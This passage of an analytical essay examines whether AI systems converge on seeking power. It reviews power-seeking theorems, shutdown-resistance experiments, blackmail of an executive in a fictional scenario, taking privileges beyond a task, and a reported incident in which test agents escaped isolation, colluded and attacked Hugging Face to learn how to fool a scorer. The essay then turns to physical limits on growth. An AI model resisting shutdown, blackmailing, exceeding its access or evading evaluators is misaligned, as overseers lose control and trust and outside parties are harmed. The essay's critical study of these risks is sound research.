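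The theorem requires a very patient agent and rewards that are never negative. If every remaining state gave a negative reward, the agent could do better by shutting down. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent learns a goal at all, that this goal is chosen at random from those that fit its training, and that the agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it knew in training.

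Under these last two assumptions, training has almost no influence on what the agent does next. Suppose a robot has learned to switch off on request in 1,000 buildings. In the next building the off state counts as new, so the theorem can still imply that at least three-quarters of the goals compatible with its training would make it resist shutdown. Real neural networks carry over what they have learned to situations that look similar. The CoinRun agent did this when it ran to the end of the level as it always had. It carried over the wrong lesson, but it didn't behave as if its preferences about new places were random. So Krakovna and Kramar are right that good behaviour in training leaves several goals possible, but their fraction isn't a realistic estimate of how often an AI will learn a bad one.

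### Optimal agents and real ones

An optimal policy can require knowledge that no real agent has. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy leads the reader to pick a winning lottery ticket, so their formula counts winning the lottery as within the reader's power. They therefore suggest a second measure, based on the best policy the agent knows how to find. They also caution that trained agents are rarely optimal and that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

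*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that agents be optimal. Its results depend instead on whether changing the inputs to a decision procedure can redirect it from one outcome to others. Suppose Pac-Man can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and values these at 10, 5 and 0, so he chooses death. Swapping the value of death with that of either fruit makes him choose to live, and he chooses death in only two of the six possible arrangements of the values. In general, if every arrangement that leads to death has n distinct rearrangements that lead to survival, and no two arrangements share one, then at least n times as many arrangements lead to survival as to death.

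The result doesn't require the agent to be rational. If Pac-Man always chose his least favourite outcome, he would still survive under four of the six arrangements. The result doesn't apply to a procedure that always chooses death, because changing its inputs can't redirect it.

The theorems' prediction depends heavily on whether the inputs redirect the agent among outcomes or only among actions. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has five actions at the start. If every action except climbing down a ladder is fatal, an agent that picks the action with the highest reward attached to it will choose one of the four fatal actions under most arrangements of the rewards. When the rewards are attached to outcomes instead, the same counting predicts that the agent will survive.

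Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will make agents easier to redirect toward different outcomes. DQN, an older method, never got out of the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, so changing the rewards could not have made its agent seek treasure in other rooms. Go-Explore, a newer method, can explore far more of the game. Turner and Tadepalli suggested in 2022 that agents were harmless mainly because they couldn't yet learn anything as complicated as resisting shutdown.

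This claim about ability is plausible, but it also offers some hope, because if developers can direct an agent towards almost any outcome, they can direct it towards outcomes in which it accepts shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli count how many settings lead to power-seeking, but a developer needs to find only one that doesn't. The danger is greatest when developers can make an agent very capable but can't tell which outcomes it is aiming for.

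Turner himself came to doubt the approach. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he called maximising an objective an unnatural way to think about the kind of AI people should want, a view he said drew on the paper about optimal policies. A footnote in the 2022 paper cites his argument that rewards shape a network during training without necessarily becoming its goal. He later conceded to a critic that thinking about optimal policies at all had been misguided, and that ignoring this criticism had made his work much less useful. He still believed that the theorems offer an interesting insight into agents that plan towards internally represented goals, and he considered the 2022 paper more likely to apply to realistic training.

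The theorems can't establish whether training produces such agents, which is an empirical question. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives one argument that it could. An AI with a broad goal that people didn't want would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Its good behaviour would earn high rewards, which would reinforce the goal behind that behaviour. After training, it could pursue the goal more openly. This argument explains how a power-seeking goal might survive training, but it assumes that the AI already has such a goal and can tell when training has ended.

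### From survival to resources

Even a sound theorem about shutdown would not by itself prove that AI would seek domination. Thorstad's remaining objection is that an AI could resist being switched off without taking anything from people. "Power" in the theorems means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent could seek it to save whales. Turner and colleagues suggest that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they call this a conjecture.

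Defenders of the theorems can reply that the off switch is one of people's main safeguards. An AI that escapes it is harder to correct, and it might gather resources to stop anyone regaining control. More resources can also mean more options, since someone with a million pounds can do almost everything that someone with a thousand can. But Gallow notes that disempowering people could also remove options, because the agent might have fewer others to interact with. Counting options alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

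An earlier theorem, from Benson-Tilsen and Soares's 2015 paper *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, deals directly with resources. The paper aimed to formalize Omohundro's argument. Its model, as Thorstad's 2024 paper describes it, divides the universe into regions, and the agent's total score is the sum of the values it assigns to what happens in each. At every step, the agent decides what to do in each region and how many resources to use there. Some actions yield new resources, which the agent can use in other regions.

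Suppose the agent cares only about building telescopes in one region, and another region contains a forest. Felling the forest uses three units of resources and yields eight, leaving five more for telescopes. The agent is indifferent to the forest, so it will fell it if those five units allow it to build more telescopes. It would leave the forest alone if felling it used nine units, or if it valued the forest more than the extra telescopes.

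Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that an agent can do great damage without hostility, because it has a use for what it takes and places no value on what it destroys. This result comes closer to supporting the convergence claim than the theorems about shutdown do, because the agent has a reason to keep expanding into new regions as long as each yields more resources than it takes to acquire. But the model runs for a fixed number of steps, so the agent eventually stops growing, like the paperclip maker with ten years to work. The conclusion also depends on the agent's indifference to the regions it strips. Thorstad objects that this makes the result a claim about how the agent weighs one thing against another, which is the question that instrumental convergence was supposed to let people avoid.

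## Do today's AI systems seek resources and resist being shut down?

Since 2025, researchers have directly tested whether trained AI systems behave as the theorems suggest. They give a language model tools and a task, announce a shutdown and record what the model does. Some models resist. That supports the convergence claim only if whatever causes the resistance would also lead a model to keep gathering resources. A model might instead be trying to finish its task, repeating a habit from training, playing a part in a story or misreading its instructions.

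### The shutdown script

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, ran the best-known experiment. They asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message warned that using the command again would run a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

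Clearer instructions made a large difference. When the user's message included an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted 67% of the time when the message explained that shutdown mattered more than the current task, and 2% of the time when shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) gives a higher figure for Grok 4, about 90% even under strengthened instructions. The difference may come from where the instruction was placed. Palisade sometimes put it in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions to a model, and found that models obeyed it less often there.

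*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suggests that the models may not have known which of two orders to obey. The team rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and applied a stricter standard, counting the model as compliant only if it immediately ran the command that would shut it down. Under the original instructions, it complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. It complied in 84% when warned that a shutdown message might come and that it must comply, and in 100% when the instructions ranked shutdown above everything else and explained how to comply.

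Gemini still complied in 100% of runs when the team told it that a newer model would replace it and that its machine would be wiped. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each version. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be up to about 0.3%, but a model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted most when it faced deletion.

In another version, where the shutdown order arrived only after the model had submitted its answers, all three models complied every time, even under the original instructions. Gemini's written reasoning also linked its resistance to unfinished work. Whenever it failed to comply after being warned, the reasoning cited a need to finish the maths or save its progress. The reasoning also often raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle, so some of the resistance may have been an attempt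 to win a game.

A critic replied under the post that the team had missed the point. The critic argued that the models had worked out that shutdown would stop them achieving a goal, which is the same reasoning that worried Omohundro, and that clear instructions had only outweighed it. Another commenter said this reasoning was narrow because it depends on the task in hand, and saw no evidence here of a general tendency to stay alive, which training might instil. The critic answered that a more capable model would apply the same narrow reasoning to more and more situations.

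Both sides seem right about different things. The models treated staying on as a means to finishing their task, as the chess robot does. But the task was only a short list of maths problems, and they stopped once they had finished it.

Thorstad adds that the task involved no serious harm, that one study of one task supports only modest conclusions, and that most of the resistance came from Grok 4. The last point is slightly too favorable to the other models, since o3 and GPT-5 resisted almost as often as Grok 4 unless they were told not to.

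### Requests to stop in the middle of work

Maths problems with a built-in off switch are an odd situation, and *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) instead used records of AI agents working on programming tasks. The researchers inserted a request to stop and noted how each model responded. Some records came from two standard tests, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and others from real developers' conversations with AI assistants. Seven recent models each received six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 records, for a total of 63,000 trials. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator.

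Models failed to stop in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on the developers' conversations. Without the signature check, the rates were mostly much higher. Biyani and colleagues also planted fake stop requests in files the models read during their work, and the correct response to these was to continue.

| Model (Terminal-Bench 2) | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a planted fake |
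|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 ignored 23% of the requests it couldn't verify, but it also ignored 31 of the 32 fakes. Gemini obeyed nearly every request, including most of the fakes. Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be caution about who is giving the order, and operators generally want that caution.

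This can't explain every case. The published percentages imply that models confirmed the signature and still failed to stop in roughly 300 of the 63,000 trials, or 0.5%. Kimi K3, for example, verified a scheduled shutdown but postponed it because it had not yet submitted a finished repair. In another trial, when it was warned that it had nearly used up its budget and ordered to stop, it responded by hurrying to apply its fix. Agents put the task first in 12% to 26% of the failures, depending on the setting. On SWE-bench, they gave no reason in about half of them.

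These low rates are reassuring only about whether models obey a request they have already received. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. Biyani and colleagues also note that every goal in their trials came from the instructions, so the trials can't show how a model would behave if training had given it a goal of its own.

### Blackmail and loyalty

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested 16 models from several companies in a fictional scenario. Each model had access to a firm's emails, which showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down later that day. Several models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs. Telling the models not to use blackmail made it rarer but did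 not eliminate it.

A misread instruction is unlikely to explain the blackmail, because nothing in the instructions called for it. Loyalty to the assigned goal can't be the whole explanation either, because some models resorted to blackmail even when the replacement system would pursue the same goal. Role-play is harder to rule out, because the researchers set up the scenario much like a thriller, leaving few other ways to prevent the shutdown and placing evidence of the affair where the model would find it. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of runs in which it wrote that it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test. The model may behave worse when the stakes seem real, which would be worrying, or it may simply continue a story it has accepted.

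Some resistance to shutdown seems to be learned from human writing. Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research in which models acted to save other models from shutdown, a behavior the researchers call peer preservation. They suggest that models may have learned this from people, who protect relatives and sometimes strangers. Instrumental convergence doesn't obviously predict this behavior, because saving another model doesn't necessarily help with the assigned task. Such a habit could make AI systems harder to switch off without leading them to pursue growth.

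### Taking more than the task needs

Growth also requires resources, but far fewer experiments have tested whether models gather more than they need. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models run a Linux computer. They defined the minimum access and resources each task required and checked whether the models took more. For example, a model asked to set up secure remote login would exceed the minimum if it also gave itself a key for later use.

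Azarm and colleagues confirmed 40 cases in 2,800 tasks, or 1.4%. To check that their method could detect such behaviour, they also explicitly instructed a model to expand its privileges and ignore signals to stop, and their automated judge flagged all 40 of these test runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate in the main experiment, 5.6%, partly because it treated a list of upcoming tasks as permission to start them. This went beyond what it was asked to do, but it looks more like a misunderstanding than an attempt to expand its role.

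In some runs, the instructions warned that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. Before corrections, the judge flagged 7 of 700 tasks when models received only this threat and 14 of 700 when they received no special warning. These counts are too small to show that the threat reduced the behaviour, but there is no sign that it increased it. Claude Opus 4.6 responded to the threat by going back to repair tasks it had failed, and wrote openly that it wanted to get above 70%. It never gave itself extra privileges.

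Models went beyond their task in 8.7% of cases when they needed 16 to 20 steps, but in only 1.0% when they needed five or fewer. This suggests that they seek more access when they are stuck, to help them finish the task. But each task allowed at most 25 steps, which may be too few for a long-term strategy of gathering resources to pay off, and newer models have replaced most of the seven models tested.

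Agents collect unnecessary information much more readily. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) describes an agent that needed one vital sign from a patient's record but also retrieved the patient's national identity number and home address. Every agent tested collected sensitive data its task didn't require. This is a serious privacy problem, but fetching a whole record for convenience doesn't make an agent better able to fetch more.

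*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) comes closer to testing growth. The researchers placed language models in a simulated world based on Sugarscape, a classic model of artificial societies. An agent used one unit of energy when it stayed still and two when it moved, needed 150 to reproduce, and died when it had none left. The agents reproduced when food was plentiful, though nobody had told them to survive or multiply. Under extreme scarcity, some of the strongest models attacked other agents more than 80% of the time. When the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a deadly zone, compliance fell from 100% to as low as 33%.

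It is striking that the agents survived and reproduced without being instructed to. But the researchers had built death and reproduction into the rules, and language models are trained on text about many games in which the aim is to stay alive. The agents may have behaved this way because the setup resembled those games.

### How easily the tendency changes

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues tested whether a model's training method affects how often it shows signs of instrumental goals, such as avoiding shutdown or making copies of itself. They gave models a set of written tasks called InstrumentalEval and checked the answers for these signs. Models trained directly by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, showed them more often than models trained mainly on human feedback. In one case, a model asked to make money turned to copying itself. But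 the models also differed in other ways, so the training method may not have caused the difference. Human feedback isn't clearly a remedy either, since Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in 2023 that models trained with more of it expressed a greater preference for avoiding shutdown.

Prompts can greatly affect how often a model shows instrumental behaviour. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) used the same test on a version of Qwen3, a model that anyone can download. The model showed instrumental behaviour in 81.7% of cases when a short addition to the prompt encouraged it, and in 2.8% when an addition discouraged it.

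A tendency that a few words can change this much doesn't look like a fixed drive. That is only partly comforting, because a prompt can also encourage the behaviour. Test answers may also reveal little about a model's motives. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes an attempt to change a small model's answers about shutdown by adjusting its internal activity, and warns that choosing "keep" over "stop" doesn't demonstrate a wish to survive.

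### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well they could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outsiders examine about 1,300 transcripts. Two were staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the third was a scientist from the safety group Redwood Research. Their findings are in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

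Many of the agents had an impossible task. They could work out the answer they had to submit, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for getting it the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked and how to fool it. In fact, OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read transcripts.

The agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, so they had not misread their instructions. They joined because they expected it to help the group. Role-play is unlikely to explain an attack that lasted days and got deep into a real company's systems. The agents seem to have attacked mostly as a means to complete a task, which they pursued with extraordinary persistence. An OpenAI research model, which the investigators call "highly persistent", accounted for about 95% of the activity.

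Habits formed in training may have contributed. One OpenAI researcher said that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some circumstances, which could explain why they followed one another's requests so readily. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, cites OpenAI's statement that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour in such cases. The July investigation did not cover this.

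The agents did acquire more than their assigned tasks allowed, including passwords, access to other computers and a collection of shared tools. They valued these things for their use in cheating. An agent that coordinated much of the group's work hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to its own test, and seemed to lose interest when others found no such link.

The agents also showed surprisingly little concern for themselves. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. This doesn't fit the simple prediction that each agent protects itself, but the theory can accommodate it. Omohundro's chess robot has to survive because nobody else will play its games. An agent that is one of hundreds sharing an aim can sacrifice itself, as a worker bee does when it stings, because the others will still pursue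 that aim. A group like this could grow even if none of its members cared about surviving.

These conclusions are uncertain. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on the investigation and had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They found mistakes in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them.

### The comparison with talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, July 2025), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that this field is repeating the mistakes of attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, and many scientists were thrilled. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted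 the signs.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in research on AI "scheming", the secret pursuit of goals that people don't want. They say this research relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, uses vague theories and describes models as if they had human intentions. If researchers tell a model to answer every question and also to shut down, its behaviour may waver between the two instructions. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the same might happen if a model were told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better, and nobody would see that as a threat to humanity. They compare a model that blackmails someone in a story to an actor playing a gangster.

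Much of this criticism has held up. Researchers have since added the controls that the early studies lacked, and these have usually made the behaviour look less like a drive to survive. When DeepMind removed the conflict between orders, the resistance disappeared. The signature check in ShutdownMod eliminated most of the disobedience in most models.

The comparison with actors is less convincing now that OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's computers, since an actor who plays a burglar doesn't commit real burglaries. It made no difference to the company whether the agents had real intentions. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot. Summerfield and colleagues never claimed that such behaviour was impossible, and they asked for better evidence because they took the risk seriously.

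Verdon said in his interview with Manifold that current AI systems have little interest in persisting. The experiments mostly support this, at least for systems that have finished their task. AI systems have nevertheless multiplied enormously because people want to use them and keep building computers to run them.

In a broader review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of AI systems available up to mid-2025. They judged it "weakly plausible" that such systems try to preserve themselves, meaning that some evidence points that way but has serious limitations. They found only two studies on whether AI can copy itself without help, and their results conflicted. None of the 19 studies was a good guide to behaviour in the real world. They add that this may be hard to fix, since responsible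 researchers can't release a dangerous system to see what it does.

### What growth-seeking would look like

*Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of simulated communities of AI agents, distinguishes self-preservation from power-seeking. It classes an action as self-preservation if the main aim is to avoid an imminent loss, such as starvation, and as power-seeking if the aim is to gain control or a surplus beyond what short-term survival requires. By this standard, most shutdown resistance isn't power-seeking, let alone a drive for endless growth.

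To show this drive, an agent would have to keep acquiring resources after it had enough for its task, and use them to acquire more. It would also have to do this across unrelated tasks, without any prompt encouraging it. An agent's behavior before it finishes its task is poor evidence, because the paperclip maker from the earlier example and a pure replicator would both start by building factories.

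A good experiment would therefore give an agent a goal it can fully achieve, leave it running with opportunities to gain money or computing power, and observe whether it takes them. DeepMind's version with the late shutdown order was a similar test of whether models resist shutdown, and the models stopped. No experiment described here has tested resource-seeking in this way.

So far there is no clear evidence that any AI system seeks open-ended growth. The Hugging Face attack comes closest, because for several days the agents used each gain in access to obtain more. But most of the agents still running stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control ended their runs. They had not yet submitted their answers, so nobody knows whether they would have stopped after passing the test.

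## How far can growth go before physics stops it?

Even an AI system that never stopped gathering resources would run short of them surprisingly soon. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power. If that use grew tenfold every century, or about 2.3% a year, it would equal the Sun's whole output in about 1,330 years. About 1,100 years after that, it would equal the output of the galaxy, which shines as brightly as tens of billions of Suns. But light takes some 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so nobody could reach most of those stars in time.

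### Waste heat

A civilisation that stayed on one planet would have to stop much earlier, because nearly all the energy it used would end up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate the effect with a simple balance. A planet warms until it radiates away as much heat as it receives, and its radiation rises with the fourth power of its temperature. So

temperature rise / original temperature = (1 + waste heat / absorbed sunlight)^(1/4) − 1

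with temperatures measured from absolute zero. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, and human energy use adds about 0.04. To warm the planet by 6 degrees, which might be enough to make ecosystems collapse worldwide, people would have to release about 500 times as much heat as they do now. At a tenfold rise per century, that takes about 270 years.

| Limit | Power (terawatts) | Years from now at 2.3% growth |
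|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 6 degrees | 10,000 | 270 |
| Waste heat warms it by 42 degrees, and it starts to lose its water | 88,000 | 360 |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 170,000 | 390 |
| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10^14 | 1,330 |
| The galaxy's whole output | about 10^25 | 2,400 |

Solar panels on the ground help a little because they heat the planet only by absorbing light that the land would have reflected, but they can't supply more power than the sunlight that arrives. Efficiency gains don't help much either. If engineers cut the waste heat from each unit of energy by nine-tenths, exponential growth would cancel the gain in a century.

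Slower growth only delays the limit. Balbi and Lingam find that if a civilisation's energy use grows 1% a year, its planet becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of exponential growth. They see three possible outcomes: the civilisation dies out, its energy use levels off, or it moves its industry into space. It could also delay the limit by reflecting sunlight away.

### From exponential to cubic growth

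Moving into space postpones the end of exponential growth by roughly a thousand years. If resources are spread evenly, a civilisation that needs 2.3% more of them each year must enlarge the radius of its territory by about 0.77% a year. Once the radius reaches 130 light years, 0.77% of it is one light year, so the frontier would have to move at the speed of light. At 1% growth, the civilisation reaches this limit at 300 light years. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) discusses the limit, which the engineer Colin McInnes named the "light cage". McInnes suggested that a civilisation might keep growing exponentially at its frontier while growth levels off in the interior, where resources have run out.

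After that, the best a civilisation can do is spread at a constant speed. Its territory is a ball whose radius grows in proportion to time, so its volume grows with the cube of time. This growth is fast at first, but its percentage rate keeps falling. A thousand years after setting out, the territory grows by 0.3% a year, and after a million years by 0.0003% a year.

This limit undermines the arithmetic behind the convergence claim. In the two-type calculation, a slightly faster type ends up with nearly everything because the ratio between the types keeps multiplying indefinitely, but physics allows that for only about a thousand years. Over 1,330 years, a type growing at 2.3% a year increases its size relative to one growing at 1.3% by a factor of about 470,000, which is usually decisive. If the slower type grows at 2.2% instead, the factor is less than 4.

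Under cubic growth, the ratio between two civilisations' volumes stops changing. If they spread at 0.9 and 0.8 of the speed of light and never meet, the faster one's volume is (0.9/0.8)³, or about 1.42, times that of the slower. It has 59% of their combined territory after a thousand years and the same share after a billion. To take over, it has to block the slower one's expansion.

### Two settlers

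Suppose two groups of settlers set out at the same moment from stars a distance d apart, in space that isn't expanding. The fast group spreads in every direction at 0.9 of light speed and the slow group at 0.8. Whoever reaches a star first keeps it. Nobody fights, but ships can fly past stars that the other group has settled. A star therefore goes to the slow group if

distance from the slow group's start / 0.8 < distance from the fast group's start / 0.9

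The slow group travels only 0.47d toward its rival before the two meet. It travels 8d in the opposite direction, because the fast group has to travel 9d to reach the same place. The stars that meet the condition therefore fill a ball 8.47d across. The fast group completely surrounds this ball in the time light takes to travel 10d, which would be 1,000 years if the groups started 100 light years apart.

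From then on, the slow group has no frontier. Its share of all settled space falls from about 10% at the moment of enclosure to about 0.01% when ten times as many years have passed, though it never loses a star.

How much the slow group keeps depends on how close the two speeds are. At 0.45 of light speed, half its rival's speed, its ball would have a radius of only 0.67d, while at 0.89 the radius would be about 45d. Nobody can travel faster than light, so groups with very advanced technology may all spread at similar speeds, which would leave large pockets to the slightly slower ones. If the fast group had to fly around the slow group's territory rather than through it, that territory would stretch about 41d away from the fast group instead of 8d.

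If a fast group could also conquer settled stars, the slow group might lose everything, as the strongest form of the convergence claim requires. That depends on whether attack is easier than defence between stars, which nobody knows. A defender can draw on the resources of a whole star system, while an attacker can use only what it can send across light years. But the attacker might combine the resources of many systems against one.

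Cosmic expansion favours the slow group. Space is expanding ever faster, so light that leaves the Earth today will never reach galaxies that are now more than about 16.5 billion light years away. Settlers can still spread steadily from galaxy to galaxy within that limit. An object thrown through expanding space loses speed relative to the galaxies around it, but a frontier doesn't, because settlers stop, gather local resources and set out again. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, compare the frontier to an aeroplane, whose engine keeps it at a steady speed through the air.

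If both groups started today, the fast one could never fully enclose a slow one more than about 1.65 billion light years away. If they started a billion light years apart, the fast group would succeed, but its territory would also reach a maximum, so the slow group's share would stop falling at about 2.3%.

### Selection at the frontier

The two groups in this example have fixed speeds. Robin Hanson, an American economist and the 2021 paper's lead author, had earlier asked what happens when settlers vary and selection acts on them as they spread. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) describes "seeds" that land at oases such as stars, build up resources there and launch more seeds. Hanson assumes that colonies have different goals and make their own choices, that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, and that the process has gone on long enough for selection to determine who is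 at the front.

Suppose each colony at the front founds two new ones on average. A colony could then launch its seeds a little sooner, or send fewer but faster ones, and still leave at least one successor. Its descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. Selection therefore keeps favoring speed over number of successors until the frontier is stable. At that point, on average exactly one of a colony's seeds survives to settle a new star, however many it launches.

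So the settlers at the front don't multiply. Selection favours the highest speed they can sustain, and they give up all their potential growth to reach it. The population does grow among the generations that fall behind. But even in an empty universe with no authority, the most favourable setting for natural selection, "maximal growth" is the wrong description of what selection favours.

Hanson also finds that if seeds face a constant risk of destruction per light year, frontier settlers launch them only after growth at their current star has begun to slow. The most successful expanders might therefore stay at a star for a long time before launching seeds.

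He compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks standing. The settlers take whatever supports rapid growth and move on, and even those who fall behind try to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. This is the bleakest version of the convergence claim, because almost nobody remains to enjoy what the settlers have gained. But many resources also go unused. Collecting most of a star's light might take too long to be worthwhile for the first settlers, and slower ones could come later and use what remained. A second wave at 79% of the first wave's speed would reach about half its volume, since 0.79³ is about 0.49. The fast group in the two-settlers example might therefore leave room for others even inside its own territory.

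Selection needs many generations to have this effect. Settlers who crossed 100,000 light years in hops of 10 would go through 10,000 generations, but settlers who sent probes straight from one galaxy to the next might go through only one. *Space races* argues that long-range settlement has few generations and uses limited resources, so competition within it might lead to different strategies. Hanson admitted that he had not modelled slower waves carefully or allowed for coordination among colonies. In Hanson (2008), frontier behaviour depends on how strongly settlers coordinate, so a single authority might be able to prevent the race.

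### The empty sky

If civilisations generally converge on growth, we might expect to see some of them. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where everybody was, and the puzzle is now called the Fermi paradox. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, cite estimates that a civilisation could spread through the galaxy in 1 to 100 million years. The galaxy's disc is about 10 billion years old, so there has been plenty of time. Either few civilisations have arisen, or they don't expand, or the ones that do haven't got here yet, or we have failed to recognise the signs.

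Hanson and colleagues think expanding civilisations exist and will arrive later. They start from the puzzle that humans seem to have appeared strangely early. If intelligent life requires several very unlikely steps, such as the origin of life and of complex cells, the chance of completing n steps in time is proportional to the available time raised to the power n. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance. Some stars last about 2,000 times as long as the Sun, so most civilisations should appear in the distant future.

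Hanson and colleagues' explanation is that civilisations won't be able to arise later, because "grabby" civilisations, which spread fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy, will have filled the universe by then. Anyone who finds it still empty must therefore be early. The model also explains why nobody has seen them. If a grabby civilisation a billion light years away spread towards Earth at half the speed of light, people here could watch it coming for a billion years. At 0.9 of light speed, they would have only about 110 million years. If such civilisations spread fast, they already occupy most of the places from which they could be seen. Hanson and colleagues estimate that they now control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, and that humanity's descendants could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

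The model is clever, but it assumes that some civilisations expand and doesn't show that they tend to. The assumption is based on life on Earth, where species and cultures have often colonised new territory when they could. The model also depends on advanced life being possible around small, long-lived stars, which many astronomers doubt. Hanson and colleagues reply that the doubters assume life must follow a path like Earth's.

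The model is more useful for showing how little expansion the convergence claim needs. Even if nearly every civilisation stayed at home, a rare exception would still fill millions of galaxies. If quiet civilisations last a million years each, the model predicts even one other in our galaxy's whole history only if fewer than about one in 10,000 turns grabby.

### Civilisations that stop

Haqq-Misra and Baum argue that the silence is evidence only against fast growth. On Earth, exponential growth in population and consumption usually ends, and civilisations elsewhere may level off or collapse for the same reasons. There could then be many slow-growing civilisations and the ruins of fast ones. They cite the !Kung San of the Kalahari as intelligent people who don't expand exponentially, and Easter Island as an example of collapse. The Easter Island example now looks doubtful, because Víctor Moreno-Mayar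 and colleagues studied the islanders' ancient DNA in 2024 and found no sign of a population collapse before European contact.

Their general point fits the physics, because exponential growth can't last. But it explains less of the silence than it seems to, because a civilisation could cross the galaxy without growing exponentially, given enough time. A frontier that advanced at an average of about 3 kilometres a second would cross it in 10 billion years, and the Voyager 1 probe is already travelling at about 17. To explain the silence, slow-growing civilisations would therefore have to be young, expand extremely slowly or have stopped expanding.

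Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, suggest that civilisations do stop growing. Studies of cities have found that wages, patents, crime and energy use rise faster than population, roughly in proportion to population to the power 1.2. If population growth follows the same rule, the population heads towards infinity in a finite time, and only a major innovation can reset its growth before resources run out. The larger the population, the sooner the next innovation must come. With an exponent of 1.2, a population 32 times larger has half as long to find it. Eventually a global civilisation fails to innovate in time and collapses, unless it sees the danger and chooses stability and well-being over growth, and in both cases it doesn't spread across the galaxy.

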